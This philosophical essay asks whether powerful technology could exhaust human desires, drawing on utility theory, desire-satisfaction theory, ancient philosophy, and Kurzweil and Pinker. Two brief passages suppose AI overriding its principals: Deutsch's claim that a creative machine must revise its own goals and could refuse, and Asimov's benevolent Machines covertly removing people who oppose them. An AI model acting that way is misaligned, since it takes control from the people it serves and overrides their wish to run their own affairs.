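# Whether advanced technology can satisfy unbounded human desires

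## What it means for desires to be unbounded or satisfied

If machines could supply almost anything a person asked for, people might run out of things to want, or each granted wish might lead to more wishes. The question is which would happen, and how much the answer depends on the machines and how much on human desire.

The exhaustion view is that sufficiently powerful technology would leave people with nothing more to want. The expansion view is that people do not run out of wants, because new technology reveals or creates more of them. Steven Pinker and Ray Kurzweil come up repeatedly in this debate. Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who writes for general readers about language, human nature and historical progress. Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has long predicted that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and merge with it.

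A desire, or want, is a state of wanting something to be the case, whether or not getting it would be good for the person. Some desires are basic motives, which are general, lasting aims such as safety, company, status or curiosity that many different things can serve. Others are specific wants for a particular thing or activity, such as a telephone or an electric guitar, and these may depend on knowing that the thing exists. In 1700, many people wanted to hear from a son at sea, but nobody wanted a telephone. The list of basic motives may be short and have hardly changed in thousands of years, while the list of specific wants grows as new products and activities appear. Both can be true of the same people, so part of the dispute over whether desires are unbounded may be about which kind to count.

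### Four claims about unbounded desire

The sentence "human desires are unbounded" can mean at least four things:

1. The list of wants has no end. At a given moment, no finite set of things would give the person everything they want.
2. More is always preferred. However much a person has, they would prefer some further amount or change. Economists call this assumption non-satiation. Satiation is the point at which more of something adds nothing a person wants.
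3. The value of getting more has no ceiling. For any level of value, however high, some amount of goods would carry the person past it.
4. New wants keep arising over time. As people meet old wants or learn of new possibilities, they form further specific wants. This is open-ended desire.

It is easy to slide from non-satiation to the absence of a ceiling, and the slide is a mistake. Let c be the amount a person consumes, and let u(c) measure how well that amount meets the person's preferences. Suppose that

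u(c) = 1 − e^(−c),

where e is the constant 2.718… The slope of this curve is e^(−c), which is positive for every c. So any increase in consumption, at any level, raises u, and the person always prefers more. But because e^(−c) never falls to zero, u never reaches 1. One unit gives u(1) = 0.63, five units give u(5) = 0.993, and ten give u(10) = 0.99995. The first unit is worth 0.63 to this person. The move from five units to ten is worth less than 0.007, and everything that anyone could ever add after the tenth unit is worth less than 0.00005. This is bounded utility: a measure of how well preferences are met that never passes a fixed ceiling, however much is supplied.

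Diminishing returns do not guarantee a ceiling either. The natural logarithm of 1 + c also rises more and more slowly, yet it passes every level in the end. It stands at 2.4 when c is ten, at 6.9 when c is a thousand, and at 13.8 when c is a million. Imagine one person with each curve. Both accept every offer of more, and both do so with dwindling enthusiasm, so the bare fact that they keep accepting cannot reveal which of them is close to a ceiling and which has none. (The inference does work in the other direction. If value has no ceiling, then whatever a person has, some larger amount is worth more to them.)

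If u records only the order in which a person ranks amounts, its ceiling is an artefact of how the ranking is written as numbers. The formula −ln(1 − u) turns u(c) back into c, which ranks every amount in the same order and has no ceiling. A claim about ceilings is therefore meaningful only if u measures more than order, such as how much each gain matters to the person or what risks they would run to get it.

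The other claims also don't imply one another. A person might want infinitely many things whose total value is finite. If the first is worth a half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the total never passes 1. An endless list doesn't require new wants either, since someone who wants to know every prime number has wanted infinitely many things from the start. A woman who wants three things today, gets them all, and wakes tomorrow wanting three others has an open-ended desire, although her list is always short. She also need not become better off over time, since each day's wants could replace the last and leave her equally well supplied every night for eighty years.

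The expansion view holds that desire is open-ended, which doesn't require value to have no ceiling. (It also concerns goods that nobody has yet invented, which a single quantity c can't represent; economists' models with new goods need more structure.) The exhaustion view, taken strictly, denies non-satiation, so at some point people would prefer no further change. A weaker version holds that people come so close to a ceiling that whatever they still wish for is trivial. On the curve 1 − e^(−c), the strict version is false and the weak one is true. A defender of the expansion view therefore has to show that new wishes will matter as well as that they will keep arising, since wishes could continue forever even if each were worth only a few hundred-thousandths of what people already had.

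### Getting what one wants, feeling satisfied and living well

The word "satisfied" causes as much trouble as "unbounded". It can describe a desire, a feeling or, more loosely, a whole life.

On the standard view, which Chris Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is fulfilled if and only if what the person wants to be the case is the case. The person need not know about it or feel anything. The stock example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit's desire is fulfilled, although he feels no satisfaction.

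People can also feel satisfied when they have not got what they wanted. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) gives the example of Al Gore, who for a time was delighted to have won a presidential election that he had not won. But people usually want more than the belief that they have something. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) notes that a person wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe it. A device that gave a mountaineer a flawless false memory of the summit would therefore not satisfy that desire, however contented the mountaineer felt. Any claim that technology could satisfy every desire has to specify whether it would provide the things people want or the sense of having them.

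A desire can also end when a person gets what they wanted and dislikes it. Heathwood once wanted a sugary breakfast cereal that he had loved as a child, got some, and hated it. He thinks the desire vanished with the first bite, so that by the time he was tasting the cereal he no longer wanted to be tasting it. A machine could therefore clear a person's whole list of wishes without making them content, because a wish can drop off the list by turning out to be a poor one.

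Whether a life is going well is a separate question. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it consists in getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Psychologists who study happiness usually measure something narrower by asking people how contented they are with their lives. Proponents of the three kinds of theory disagree about how much one can learn about well-being from the answers.

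The desire-satisfaction theory is the most relevant to a world of granted wishes because, in its simplest version, every granted wish is good in itself for the person who made it, and satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. Some desire theorists count only informed desires, which are those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. One attraction of the theory is that it doesn't count something as a benefit to a person who has no interest in it and never will. It is hard to believe that such things could improve that person's life.

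The philosopher Fred Feldman's case of Stoicus shows how the desire theory differs from hedonism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the case in *AI Wellbeing* while asking whether an artificial system could have well-being at all. Stoicus wants peace and quiet as ends in themselves, and he gets them without feeling any sensory pleasure or pain. He is satisfied with this life and dies happy. If well-being were a sum of pleasant sensations, his well-being would be zero, which seems wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the case to support the desire theory, which implies that he lives well. However, the case does not refute every kind of hedonism. Heathwood points out that a person can take pleasure in a fact, such as the fact that the house is quiet, without having any particular sensation. A hedonist who counts that kind of pleasure can agree that Stoicus lives well. An objective-list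 theorist may still object that this picture of a good life leaves out friendship and achievement.

Stoicus wants little, has all of it, and needs no advanced technology to get it. He matters to the question of unbounded desire mainly because such a person is conceivable, so nothing in the meaning of "desire" requires desires to multiply. Showing that human desires do multiply requires evidence about human beings.

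How good Stoicus's life is, however, depends on how a desire theorist counts fulfilled and frustrated desires. On a summative theory, each fulfilled desire adds to the value of a life in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one subtracts in the same way. Suppose all desires are equally strong. A man who wants three things and gets all three scores 3, while a woman who wants a hundred things and gets ninety scores 90 − 10 = 80. Her life counts as much better than his, even though only he has everything he wants. On this theory, the best use of a powerful technology would be to give people as many strong new desires as it could satisfy.

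Parfit thought this could not be right. He imagines offering to inject his reader with an addictive drug. The reader would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which Parfit's ample supplies would let them fulfil at once. A summative theory implies that the reader should accept, but Parfit expected that few people would. He proposed counting only "global" desires, which concern a large part of one's life or the whole of it. Someone who does not want to live as an addict then gains nothing from the daily dose, and Stoicus, who is living just the life he wants, counts as well off. However, some people seldom or never form desires about their lives as a whole, and it would be odd if nothing could benefit them.

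The drug example suggests that when a technology creates wants and then satisfies them, this does not by itself establish that anyone is better off. It does not prove, against the expansion view, that creating and meeting wants achieves nothing. Heathwood notes that the addict is disposed to take the drug each morning, yet taking it seems to hold no real appeal. Electric guitars do appeal to the people who want them. If real appeal is what counts, the drug is a good model for only some of the new wants that inventions bring.

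Satisfying desires by reducing them is equally suspect. Someone who cannot get what he wants may train himself to want only what he can get. If he succeeds, he has everything he wants, but his situation still looks unfortunate. Heathwood lists this among the standing difficulties for desire theories. People can be fully satisfied by getting more or by wanting less, and the oldest arguments on the subject are about which to do.

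### Plato, Epicurus and Hobbes

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BCE, Socrates argues with Callicles, an ambitious Athenian who maintains that a man should let his desires grow as great as possible and find the means to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether it is then wrong to say that people who want nothing are happy. Callicles replies that it is, because otherwise "stones and corpses would be extremely happy".

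Socrates answers with a parable about two men who each own jars for wine, honey, milk and other things, all of which are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he thinks no more about them. The other man's jars leak, so he must keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Callicles is unmoved, and replies that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and that a pleasant life consists in "the largest possible amount of inflow".

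The leaky jars in Plato's parable never grow in size or number. They represent wants that recur, like hunger, and a steady enough flow would keep them full for ever. The parable also depends heavily on scarcity, since much of the second man's misery comes from the toil of fetching, which a sufficiently powerful machine would remove. Socrates has another argument, which abundance would not answer. He asks whether a man with an itch, free to scratch as much as he likes, could live happily by scratching all his life. Callicles says yes, with some irritation. The scratcher lacks for nothing, so anyone who thinks his life is a poor one must object to something other than unmet desire.

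Epicurus, writing a few generations later, thought that the sound jar was within nearly everyone's reach. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into the natural and the groundless, and the natural into the necessary and the unnecessary. Necessary desires are for what people need to be happy, to be free of bodily discomfort, or to live at all. Once free from pain and fear, a person has nothing further to seek. *Principal Doctrines* adds that when the pain of need has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. This is a stronger claim than bounded utility, because the Epicurean reaches the maximum and stays there, on bread and water if need be, whereas the curve 1 − e^(−c) keeps rising towards its limit without reaching it.

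Epicurus says natural wealth is limited and easy to obtain, but the wealth that groundless desires pursue, which he traces to "vain fancies", has no limit. In one translation it "recedes to an infinite distance", so acquiring more brings a person no nearer to it. He therefore accepts that some human desires are limitless but denies that supplying more, by any technology, could cure them. The cure is to correct the mistaken opinions behind them. This gives him a version of the exhaustion view that needs almost no technology. The view depends, though, on his distinction between natural and groundless desires, which is hard to apply to anything new. A desire for an electric guitar, for example, is not necessary in his sense, but whether it is a harmless variation on a natural pleasure or the start of a futile pursuit seems to depend on the person.

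In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejects the ideal of a mind at rest. He argues that there is no final aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. Happiness in this life, which he calls felicity, is "a continual progress of the desire from one object to another", and a man whose desires have ended can no more go on living than one whose senses have stopped. Callicles had similarly compared a life without desire to that of a stone, but he was recommending a way of life to men strong enough to lead it, whereas Hobbes is describing everyone. Hobbes also holds that people call good whatever they desire, which leaves him no obvious way to dismiss a desire as groundless, as Epicurus does.

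Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argues that people seek more power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, sometimes even when they expect no greater delight from it and could be content with a moderate amount. A perfectly reliable supply might end the restlessness that comes from this insecurity. But Hobbes also observes that kings who have secured their power, at home by laws and abroad by wars, go on to want fame from new conquests, ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their excellence in some art. Insecurity cannot explain those desires, and a guaranteed supply would not remove them.

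## The genie who grants every wish

A genie is a convenient test of the exhaustion view because it removes every limit on supply, leaving only desires to examine. Suppose a genie offers to grant whatever a person wishes, as often as they like and for free. Would that person ever stop asking? The genies of old tales tend to grant wishes literally, and *AIs as Modern Genies* describes those tales as being about the gap between a wish as stated and as intended, but the genie here gives people what they mean.

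An argument that they would runs as follows:

1. At any time, a person has finitely many wishes.
2. The genie can grant each of them.
3. Granting them creates no new wishes.
4. So the person's wishes come to an end.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 3 rules out only wishes that arise from the granting of earlier ones. A woman who has had every wish granted by noon will be hungry again by evening, and next week she may hear a neighbour playing the cello and want to learn. The argument needs the broader premise that no new wishes arise from any source, and that premise is false because people get hungry again.

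A defender of the exhaustion view might reply that the woman could give the genie a standing order for a meal whenever she is hungry, or simply for whatever she comes to want, and never speak to it again. But she would still have new wishes every day. A fast enough genie could leave her with no unmet wishes at nearly every moment, but the exhaustion view is true only if she stops having new ones.

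### How far the premises hold

Premise 1 matters less than it seems to. Someone who wants to know every prime number has an endless list of wishes, but can ask for them all in one sentence, and the genie need not deliver the primes one at a time. Even a finite list will never run out if new wishes keep replacing the ones granted.

Premise 2 does not distinguish between granting each wish and granting all of them together. In an essay included in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker lists goals that natural selection has built into people: comfort, pleasure, reputation, curiosity, power, status and the well-being of loved ones. He adds that these may trade off against one another. Some trade-offs come from shortages of time or money, which a genie could fix. Others arise because the wishes themselves are incompatible.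 For example, nobody can spend a comfortable night in bed and also honestly earn a reputation for having spent that night on a frozen ledge.

Premise 3 is false as it stands, since a new house brings a wish for furniture. It is also stronger than the argument needs. Let r be the average number of new wishes that each granted wish leads to, and suppose for simplicity that new wishes have no other source. Someone who starts with n wishes will then make, on average,

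n(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = n/(1 − r)

wishes in all, provided r is less than 1. Ten wishes grow to twenty if r is 0.5, to a hundred if r is 0.9, and to a thousand if r is 0.99, but the process still ends. If every granted wish brings exactly one more, the list never gets shorter. If r stays above 1, the list tends to grow, and a faster genie only makes it grow sooner. So the dispute is about whether granted wishes go on producing replacements at a high enough rate, and reflection on genies can't supply the number. It may depend on wishes that nobody can yet imagine. The count also leaves out how much each wish matters.

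Wishing for more wishes makes sense only when wishes are limited, as in stories that allow three, and even then it doesn't show that anyone's desires are boundless. The wisher may be insuring against wants they can't foresee, much as Hobbes thought people pursue power to be sure of keeping what they have.

The wish never to run out of things to want causes more trouble. If the genie grants it, the person keeps having new wishes. If the genie can't grant it, premise 2 is false and at least one wish remains unmet. Either way, the person's wishes don't end unless the person gives up this wish or the genie removes it. The exhaustion argument can therefore succeed only for people who don't have this wish or can lose it. Stoicus, who is content with his peace and quiet, might be one of them, but Kurzweil thinks most people are not like that.

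### Kurzweil's gambler

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book of forecasts about computers overtaking human intelligence, opens with a story about a gambler who has died. He had not expected to reach heaven, though on reflection he thinks he showed some kindness in life. The place is more beautiful than he had imagined, with crystal chandeliers, handmade carpets, sumptuous food and beautiful women who seem intrigued by him. He tries roulette, and his number keeps coming up. He also wins at the gaming tables, and his winnings excite the staff and the women.

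This goes on for months, and he never loses. He grows restless, and winning begins to lose its meaning. In anguish, he tells the angel who seems to be in charge that he can't take any more. He says that heaven is not for him and that he had always supposed he was bound for the "other place", and the angel replies that this is the other place.

Kurzweil retells from memory an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone* that he saw as a child. He doesn't recall its title and suggests "Be Careful What You Wish For". The episode is "A Nice Place to Visit" (1960). According to the synopsis in FilmAffinity's entry for the series, the hero is a small-time criminal whom the police shoot after he robs a pawn shop. Kurzweil's version, in which the hero is a gambler, suits his purpose better because a gambler usually wants some element of chance as well as the money, while a thief may want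 only the money.

The moral that Kurzweil draws is that people like solving problems but don't want them all solved, or at least not too quickly. They are "more attached to the problems than to the solutions". He gives death as an example. People go to extraordinary lengths to delay it, yet he thinks that it gives value to time, and that a human mind with unlimited time would end up like the gambler. (Whether it would is a question about boredom and purpose as much as about desire.)

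He then predicts that in the twenty-first century human beings and their computers will be able to solve "age-old problems of need, if not desire". This could mean that technology will solve problems of need but not desire, or that it will solve problems of need and perhaps even desire. The first reading fits the story better, since the gambler already has everything he needs. On that reading, the prologue predicts an end to shortage but leaves desire as an open problem, so it doesn't endorse the exhaustion view.

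Kurzweil also asks whether people have the psychological capacity for all the good things ahead. He answers that they probably don't, but that this might change too. He doesn't say here what the change would be, and the result depends on it. If it removed the gambler's boredom, he could enjoy winning forever, but it would satisfy him by altering what he wants, like the man who trains himself to want only what he can get. Widening his interests instead would send him back to the angel with more to ask for.

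The gambler's misery is no evidence of how it would feel to have every desire met, because some of his desires are unmet. He wants to leave, and he presumably also wants a game he could lose, which nobody offers him.

The genie could easily have given him a fair roulette wheel, but he would still like to win. On a wheel with 38 pockets, a bet on a single number wins one spin in 38 on average, and three such wins in a row come up about once in 55,000 attempts. The genie could rig the wheel so that he always wins, or leave the outcome open, but it could not guarantee that he wins every spin of a wheel that might really have gone against him. This is the gap in premise 2 again, since he can have either thing but not both at once.

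The genie might instead deceive him about the risk, as the casino in a way does. He enjoys his early winnings while he thinks they are remarkable luck. But if he wants real risk, a convincing illusion won't give him what he wants, any more than a false memory of the summit satisfies the mountaineer.

The story counts against premise 3. While he was alive, the gambler had no need to wish for a chance of losing, because every casino gave him one. He had a reason to want it only once he began to win every game, so granting one wish led to another. Because this is a television plot, it can show only that this is conceivable. Yet if Kurzweil is right that people are attached to having problems, they have something close to a wish never to run out of things to want, and the exhaustion argument fails for them. His moral may be too broad, because people can enjoy some problems, such as crosswords,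 and still want others, such as toothache, abolished.

### Pinker on genies and magic

Pinker uses the genie to discuss the side effects of wishes, rather than whether the wisher would run out of things to want. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, mentions a genie who grants three wishes, the last of which has to undo the other two. He uses it to mock the fear that an AI would pursue a goal literally and ruin everything else people care about. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker traces that fear to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared a machine that learns to a "djinnee". In the stories Wiener alluded to, a wisher comes to regret a wish because of its side effects.

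In discussing machines, Pinker complains that people picture intelligence as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion" that one can have in larger or smaller amounts. He repeated the complaint in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the Oxford physicist and quantum computing pioneer that the podcaster Joseph Walker hosted and published. Pinker said there that intelligence is a gadget that can solve certain problems in certain environments, and that it is a mistake to treat it as magic that can bring about anything we imagine.

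His main reason concerns knowledge. No machine can deduce the cure for a disease from first principles, because somebody has to run the clinical trials, and trials take as long as they take. In the essay that Aaronson published, Pinker called artificial intelligences "better and better gadgets", and in a follow-up he wrote that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. If so, premise 2 is false of any real machine, which would have to answer many wishes with a request to wait. (The point about experiments has aged better than the picture of separate gadgets, since single AI models now handle a far wider range of tasks than that picture suggests.)

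Deutsch agreed that experiments limit the pace, but argued that a machine able to solve any problem must be free to look anywhere. In 1900, nobody could have foreseen that abundant electricity would come from the properties of the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would have missed that solution. Deutsch thinks the machine must also be able to revise its own values, because it will face conflicting goals, and he concludes that a creative machine can't be an obedient one. If he is right, a servant able to grant every wish is impossible in principle, because any machine with that ability could also refuse. Pinker could see why such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but not why it would need none on its goals. His reply seems reasonable. A chemist can search very widely for a cure without reconsidering whether to cure anyone, although Deutsch could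 answer that an entirely open-ended search might lead the chemist to reconsider even that aim.

This does little damage to the thought experiment, because a thought experiment need not describe something that anyone could build. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson responds to Pinker's comparison of superintelligence to the superpowers of a comic-book hero. Aaronson considers an idea coherent if we would be able to recognise the thing when we saw it. A perpetual motion machine passes this test, though presumably nobody could make one, whereas a square circle does not. A genie who cures diseases overnight is coherent in the same sense as the perpetual motion machine, and imagining one lets us hold supply fixed and study desire.

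A gambler who wants a guaranteed win in an open game is asking for something contradictory, like a square circle. Aaronson imagines a boss who demands a square circle on his desk by tomorrow morning. The employee would start to wonder what the boss really wanted, and whether four arcs meeting at corners would do. A genie would likewise have to ask what the gambler really wanted. So the genie in the thought experiment should grant every coherent wish, but we should not assume that all of a person's coherent wishes are compatible.

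Pinker's objection about the limits of real machines also mainly weakens arguments that use the genie to predict that people will run out of wishes. If people would keep wishing even with a perfect genie, they would probably keep wishing with a weaker machine that leaves some of their wishes unmet. But even if they would eventually stop with a perfect genie, they might not stop with any machine that engineers could build.

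On wants themselves, Pinker (2018) comes close to the expansion view in *Enlightenment Now*. He lists harms that still afflict the world, such as extreme poverty and war, and says we can worry about whether the figures will ever reach zero when we get closer. Even if some do, he expects people to discover "more harms to rectify and new ways to enrich human experience". He also told Walker that he often cites Deutsch's motto that solutions create new problems, which people must solve in turn.

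The motto seems to deny premise 3, but some of the new problems it covers are side effects that a perfect genie would avoid, as when a factory ends one shortage and pollutes a river. The new ways of enriching experience are harder to remove, because they don't depend on anything having gone wrong. Pinker asserts that they will keep appearing without arguing for it separately in that passage, though the two centuries of progress he documents give him some grounds.

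### A critic on Kurzweil's promise

The science writer Adam Becker describes the world that Kurzweil expects after the Singularity in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). The Singularity is the point at which technological progress becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. In Becker's account of Kurzweil's view, there will then be no poverty, disease or want, and nearly all-powerful machines will satisfy all human desires immediately.

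Those are Becker's words, while the remarks he quotes from Kurzweil are about people becoming funnier, sexier and better at music, and living as long as they want. These are promises of greater abilities, and someone who becomes much better at music may well find more music that they want to play. Even taken at face value, the promise to satisfy every desire immediately doesn't imply that desires will end. It describes the woman whose genie is so quick that her list is always empty, and she may keep forming new wishes all her life.

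Becker argues for much of his chapter that the machines will not arrive on Kurzweil's schedule, because exponential trends always end. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He cites economists who found that keeping up this pace took eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. This objection matters because Kurzweil is making a prediction, not posing a thought experiment, so his scenario has to be feasible. He can reply that those figures measure human effort, and that he expects machines to take over the research. The dispute would then be about how much machines would speed it up.

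Becker's other complaint is that the appeal of the Singularity lies in a promise to fit all questions, needs and desires to "the single Procrustean solution of code and compute". Procrustes, in Greek legend, stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. Becker illustrates the promise with Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which benevolent Machines run the world's economy. When some people try to thwart them, the Machines quietly move those people to where they can do no damage, and a character explains that the Machine must not make humanity unhappy. But the people who were moved wanted to be rid of the Machines, and they did not get their wish. A system that guarantees happiness can still leave desires unmet, such as the desire to run one's own affairs.

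### Pleasure machines and private worlds

In *Genie's End*, an essay posted on a site for software developers, Aram Panasenco tries to forecast what people would ask of a perfect genie, and in what order. He imagines a superintelligent machine that follows each person's instructions within some guardrails and grants unlimited wishes. He expects people to begin with immortality and go on to mansions, cruise ships, food and gadgets. Many would then ask for stronger and stronger drugs until they reached a state equivalent to permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre, known as wireheading. Those who avoided this would ask for human-looking robots as perfect partners, friends or whole communities, and would finally move into artificial worlds built to their own specifications. He predicts that everyone would end up wireheaded, living in a private world, or dead by choice.

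Panasenco supports this bleak list mainly with a general remark that people are social but crave control and fear being hurt. That may explain why some people would prefer a robot companion, but not why everybody would. A father who wants his daughter's love does not get it from a perfect copy of her that he commissioned, and he may know this when he makes his wishes.

The forecast also limits the genie's power. Panasenco expects an immortal population to grow at least exponentially, while the Sun's output stays constant. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for roughly 4 × 10²² people at ten kilowatts each. If the population doubled every fifty years, eight billion people would reach that number after about 42 doublings, or 2,100 years. After that, the genie could not grant everyone's wishes both to have children and to stay alive and comfortable. Panasenco suggests that the cautious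 claim an unoccupied star and use its energy to drive it towards another galaxy.

In his forecast, the dead stop wishing, but the wireheaded person presumably still wants the stimulation to continue. An MIT Technology Review essay about what the opposite of a singularity might be offers a better description of that condition. In mathematics, a fixed point is one that a function maps to itself, and the essay defines a "societal fixed point" as a state that keeps reinforcing itself, such as one in which many people stay plugged into the internet watching videos for ever. A wireheaded person's desires would be at a fixed point, because satisfying them each day would lead only to the same desires the next day. Much like the addict in Parfit's example, the person would keep wanting but form no new wishes.

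Panasenco compares the private worlds to a perfect video game that never ends, in which the player chooses the genre, the story and "the bounds within which you're willing to be surprised". Kurzweil's gambler did not have this last choice. A player who can ask for surprises, including the chance of losing, can keep finding new things to want. Panasenco imagines people pursuing ever darker fantasies in these worlds for a thousand or a million years, so in his account they would still have wishes, though he fears what they would become.

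## The caveman's wish

A genie can grant only the wishes that somebody thinks to make. Suppose one offers a man living in a cave 30,000 years ago anything he likes. He asks for more meat, a fire that never goes out and a cave that bears can't enter. He doesn't ask for antibiotics, novels or video calls, because it has never occurred to him that they could exist. Once he has his three wishes, he may say that he wants nothing else. That may be true at the time, but his list would be a very poor guide to what his descendants would want.

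Defenders of the expansion view can use this story to suggest that people today are in much the same position. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can wish only for what they can conceive.
2. New technology widens what people can conceive.
3. So any list of wishes that people write today leaves out things that people will want later.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that people will want some of the things they newly conceive of. This premise is needed because people can conceive of a thing without wanting it, as most people do with tubas. History since the caveman makes the premise hard to deny.

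Even with this addition, the conclusion is weaker than the expansion view. Suppose human beings could only ever want a fixed collection of a million things, and each generation discovers a thousand of them. At twenty-five years to a generation, the discoveries would continue for 25,000 years and then stop. Almost every list written in that time would be incomplete. People living then would see new wants appear all their lives, and could not tell from this that the collection was finite.

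Failing to think of further wishes is weak evidence that there are none. The caveman could have imagined having meat, fire and a safe cave, found nothing else to ask for, and concluded that people would have nothing left to want. Someone today could reason the same way about a future with perfect health, good friends and a palace. The argument is less effective at proving that wants are endless.

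Premise 1 also underrates what the caveman could wish for. People have long wished for things far beyond their technology. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which is around four thousand years old, the hero seeks eternal life. A caveman might well ask to fly, to live forever, or to have his dead daughter back, and technology has since delivered only flight. His list could therefore include things that still don't exist, as well as leaving out things that now do.

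The caveman may also ask for meat simply because he is hungry. In *Chasing Immortality* (Hamilton, 2005), a magazine interview, Kurzweil describes a hierarchy of needs in which people who have air worry about food, and those who have food worry about shelter. He thinks most people have already moved on to the needs of the ego, and beyond those to a desire to create meaningful knowledge. If Kurzweil is right, the genie could feed the caveman for a month, ask him again, and get a different list without any new invention, perhaps one that includes songs about his hunting. If invention stopped, the caveman's list would stop growing too if only his imagination had limited it. But if hunger had limited it, he would keep moving up the hierarchy, and whether he ever finished would depend on whether the desire for knowledge at the top can run out.

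### Who first told the story

It is safer to treat the caveman story as a common argument than as Kurzweil's. He makes similar points in two places, but neither involves a caveman with a wish. In the same interview, he complains that people who picture the future tend to change one thing and leave everything else as it is, as in Steven Spielberg's film *Artificial Intelligence*, which has human-level cyborgs and ordinary coffee makers. The caveman makes this mistake when he pictures his own life with more meat. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says the future will be more remarkable than anyone can imagine, because each person's imagination is limited, while thousands or millions of people will be applying theirs.

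Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the technology magazine *Wired*, makes a closely related point in *Better Than Human* (2012), an essay on automation and jobs. He observes that nobody in ancient Rome wished to "watch cartoons while riding to Athens in climate-controlled comfort", and that no citizen of Shanghai two hundred years ago would have said they would buy a tiny slab for talking to faraway friends before buying indoor plumbing.

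The Roman lacks the idea of a cartoon, but the citizen of Shanghai may well have wanted to talk to faraway friends. The second example is surprising because people would put this ahead of plumbing. So even a complete list of wishes, if anyone could write one, might be a poor guide to which ones people would pay for first.

Kelly also claims that machines create many of the wishes they fulfil, which the caveman's story doesn't suggest. Video games, for example, gave millions of teenage boys the urge to design games for a living, which no Victorian boy had. Premise 2 requires only that inventions make new wishes possible. Kelly's stronger claim fits game design better than flight, since people wanted to fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

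Asked about limits to progress in *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), the transcript of a talk with questions, he says he doesn't think it is infinite, because physics, chemistry and its own history constrain what can come next. But he thinks the space of possibilities is so huge that it "could be infinite to us". That is compatible with the fixed collection of a million things, if the collection is too large for anyone to reach the end of it.

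### Uranium in 1900

Deutsch's example of uranium resembles the caveman's story, since someone asked in 1900 how to produce ample electricity for the year 2000 would not have named uranium. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a great deal of energy, but they had hardly explored the uranium atom. Deutsch's general point to Walker was that people can't tell in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will require. For example, he noted that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles.

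The person in 1900 already knows what they want, though, and would recognise success when the lights stayed on. Only the means would surprise them. Similarly, the caveman doesn't know about antibiotics, but he knows what it is to want a wound to heal. His ignorance of novels is different, because he may have no goal that he would recognise a novel as meeting. The uranium example therefore shows that nobody can list all the means by which technology will meet people's wants, but it doesn't show that nobody can list the wants. A defender of the exhaustion view could accept everything Deutsch says about uranium and still hold that people will be satisfied once they have their electricity, however it is produced.

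The example also makes the future look a little stranger than it was. Coal and falling water still generated more than half of the world's electricity in 2000, and both had driven power stations in 1900. A person who answered "coal" would have done fairly well. (This doesn't refute Deutsch, who was asking about abundance, since burning coal has limits of its own.)

But what counts as an end rather than a means depends on how far back one looks. Electricity was a goal in 1900 only because people had learned that it could provide light and motion, and hardly anyone in 1700 would have thought to ask for it. Once it was cheap, people also used it for things nobody had in mind when they asked for more of it, such as the electric guitar. An unforeseen means to a familiar end can therefore lead people to pursue new ends that nobody predicted.

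### Pinker on the year 3000

The strongest objection to the caveman argument is that the new things people want serve very old motives. In *Life in the Fourth Millennium*, Pinker (2000) tries to predict what life will be like in a thousand years. He grants that today's world would have been inconceivable to nearly all our ancestors, but he expects the future to be recognisable because human nature will stay the same.

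Pinker bases this on the view that people inherit a standard set of mental equipment. It includes concepts for dealing with space, time, small numbers, living things and other minds, as well as emotions about things, such as curiosity, fear and disgust, and emotions about people, such as love, guilt, pride and lust. He doesn't expect evolution to alter this equipment much, since a trait spreads only if the people who have it have more babies, worldwide, for thousands of generations, and a thousand years is only about forty generations. Genetic engineering could work faster, but he doubts that people will accept it for their babies when they recoil from genetically modified soybeans.

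If minds stay as they are, technology has to adapt to them. Pinker's example is the windows and icons on a computer screen, which have nothing to do with how the machine works inside and exist because people are good at seeing and handling objects. He predicted that machines would come to understand speech and recognise faces, as they now do, and that e-mail would spread only until the extra convenience no longer made up for the lost pleasure of being with people. If our descendants have transporter rooms, he writes, the rooms will be crammed at Thanksgiving and Christmas. He expects jealousy, sibling rivalry and status-seeking to keep our descendants awake at night and supply the plots of their fiction.

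On this reading, the caveman wanted more than his list suggested. He asked for meat, fire and a safe cave because he wanted food, warmth and security. If the genie had also asked about his family and his rivals, the caveman's answers would soon have covered love, pride and revenge. If so, 30,000 years of invention have added almost nothing to what people basically want.

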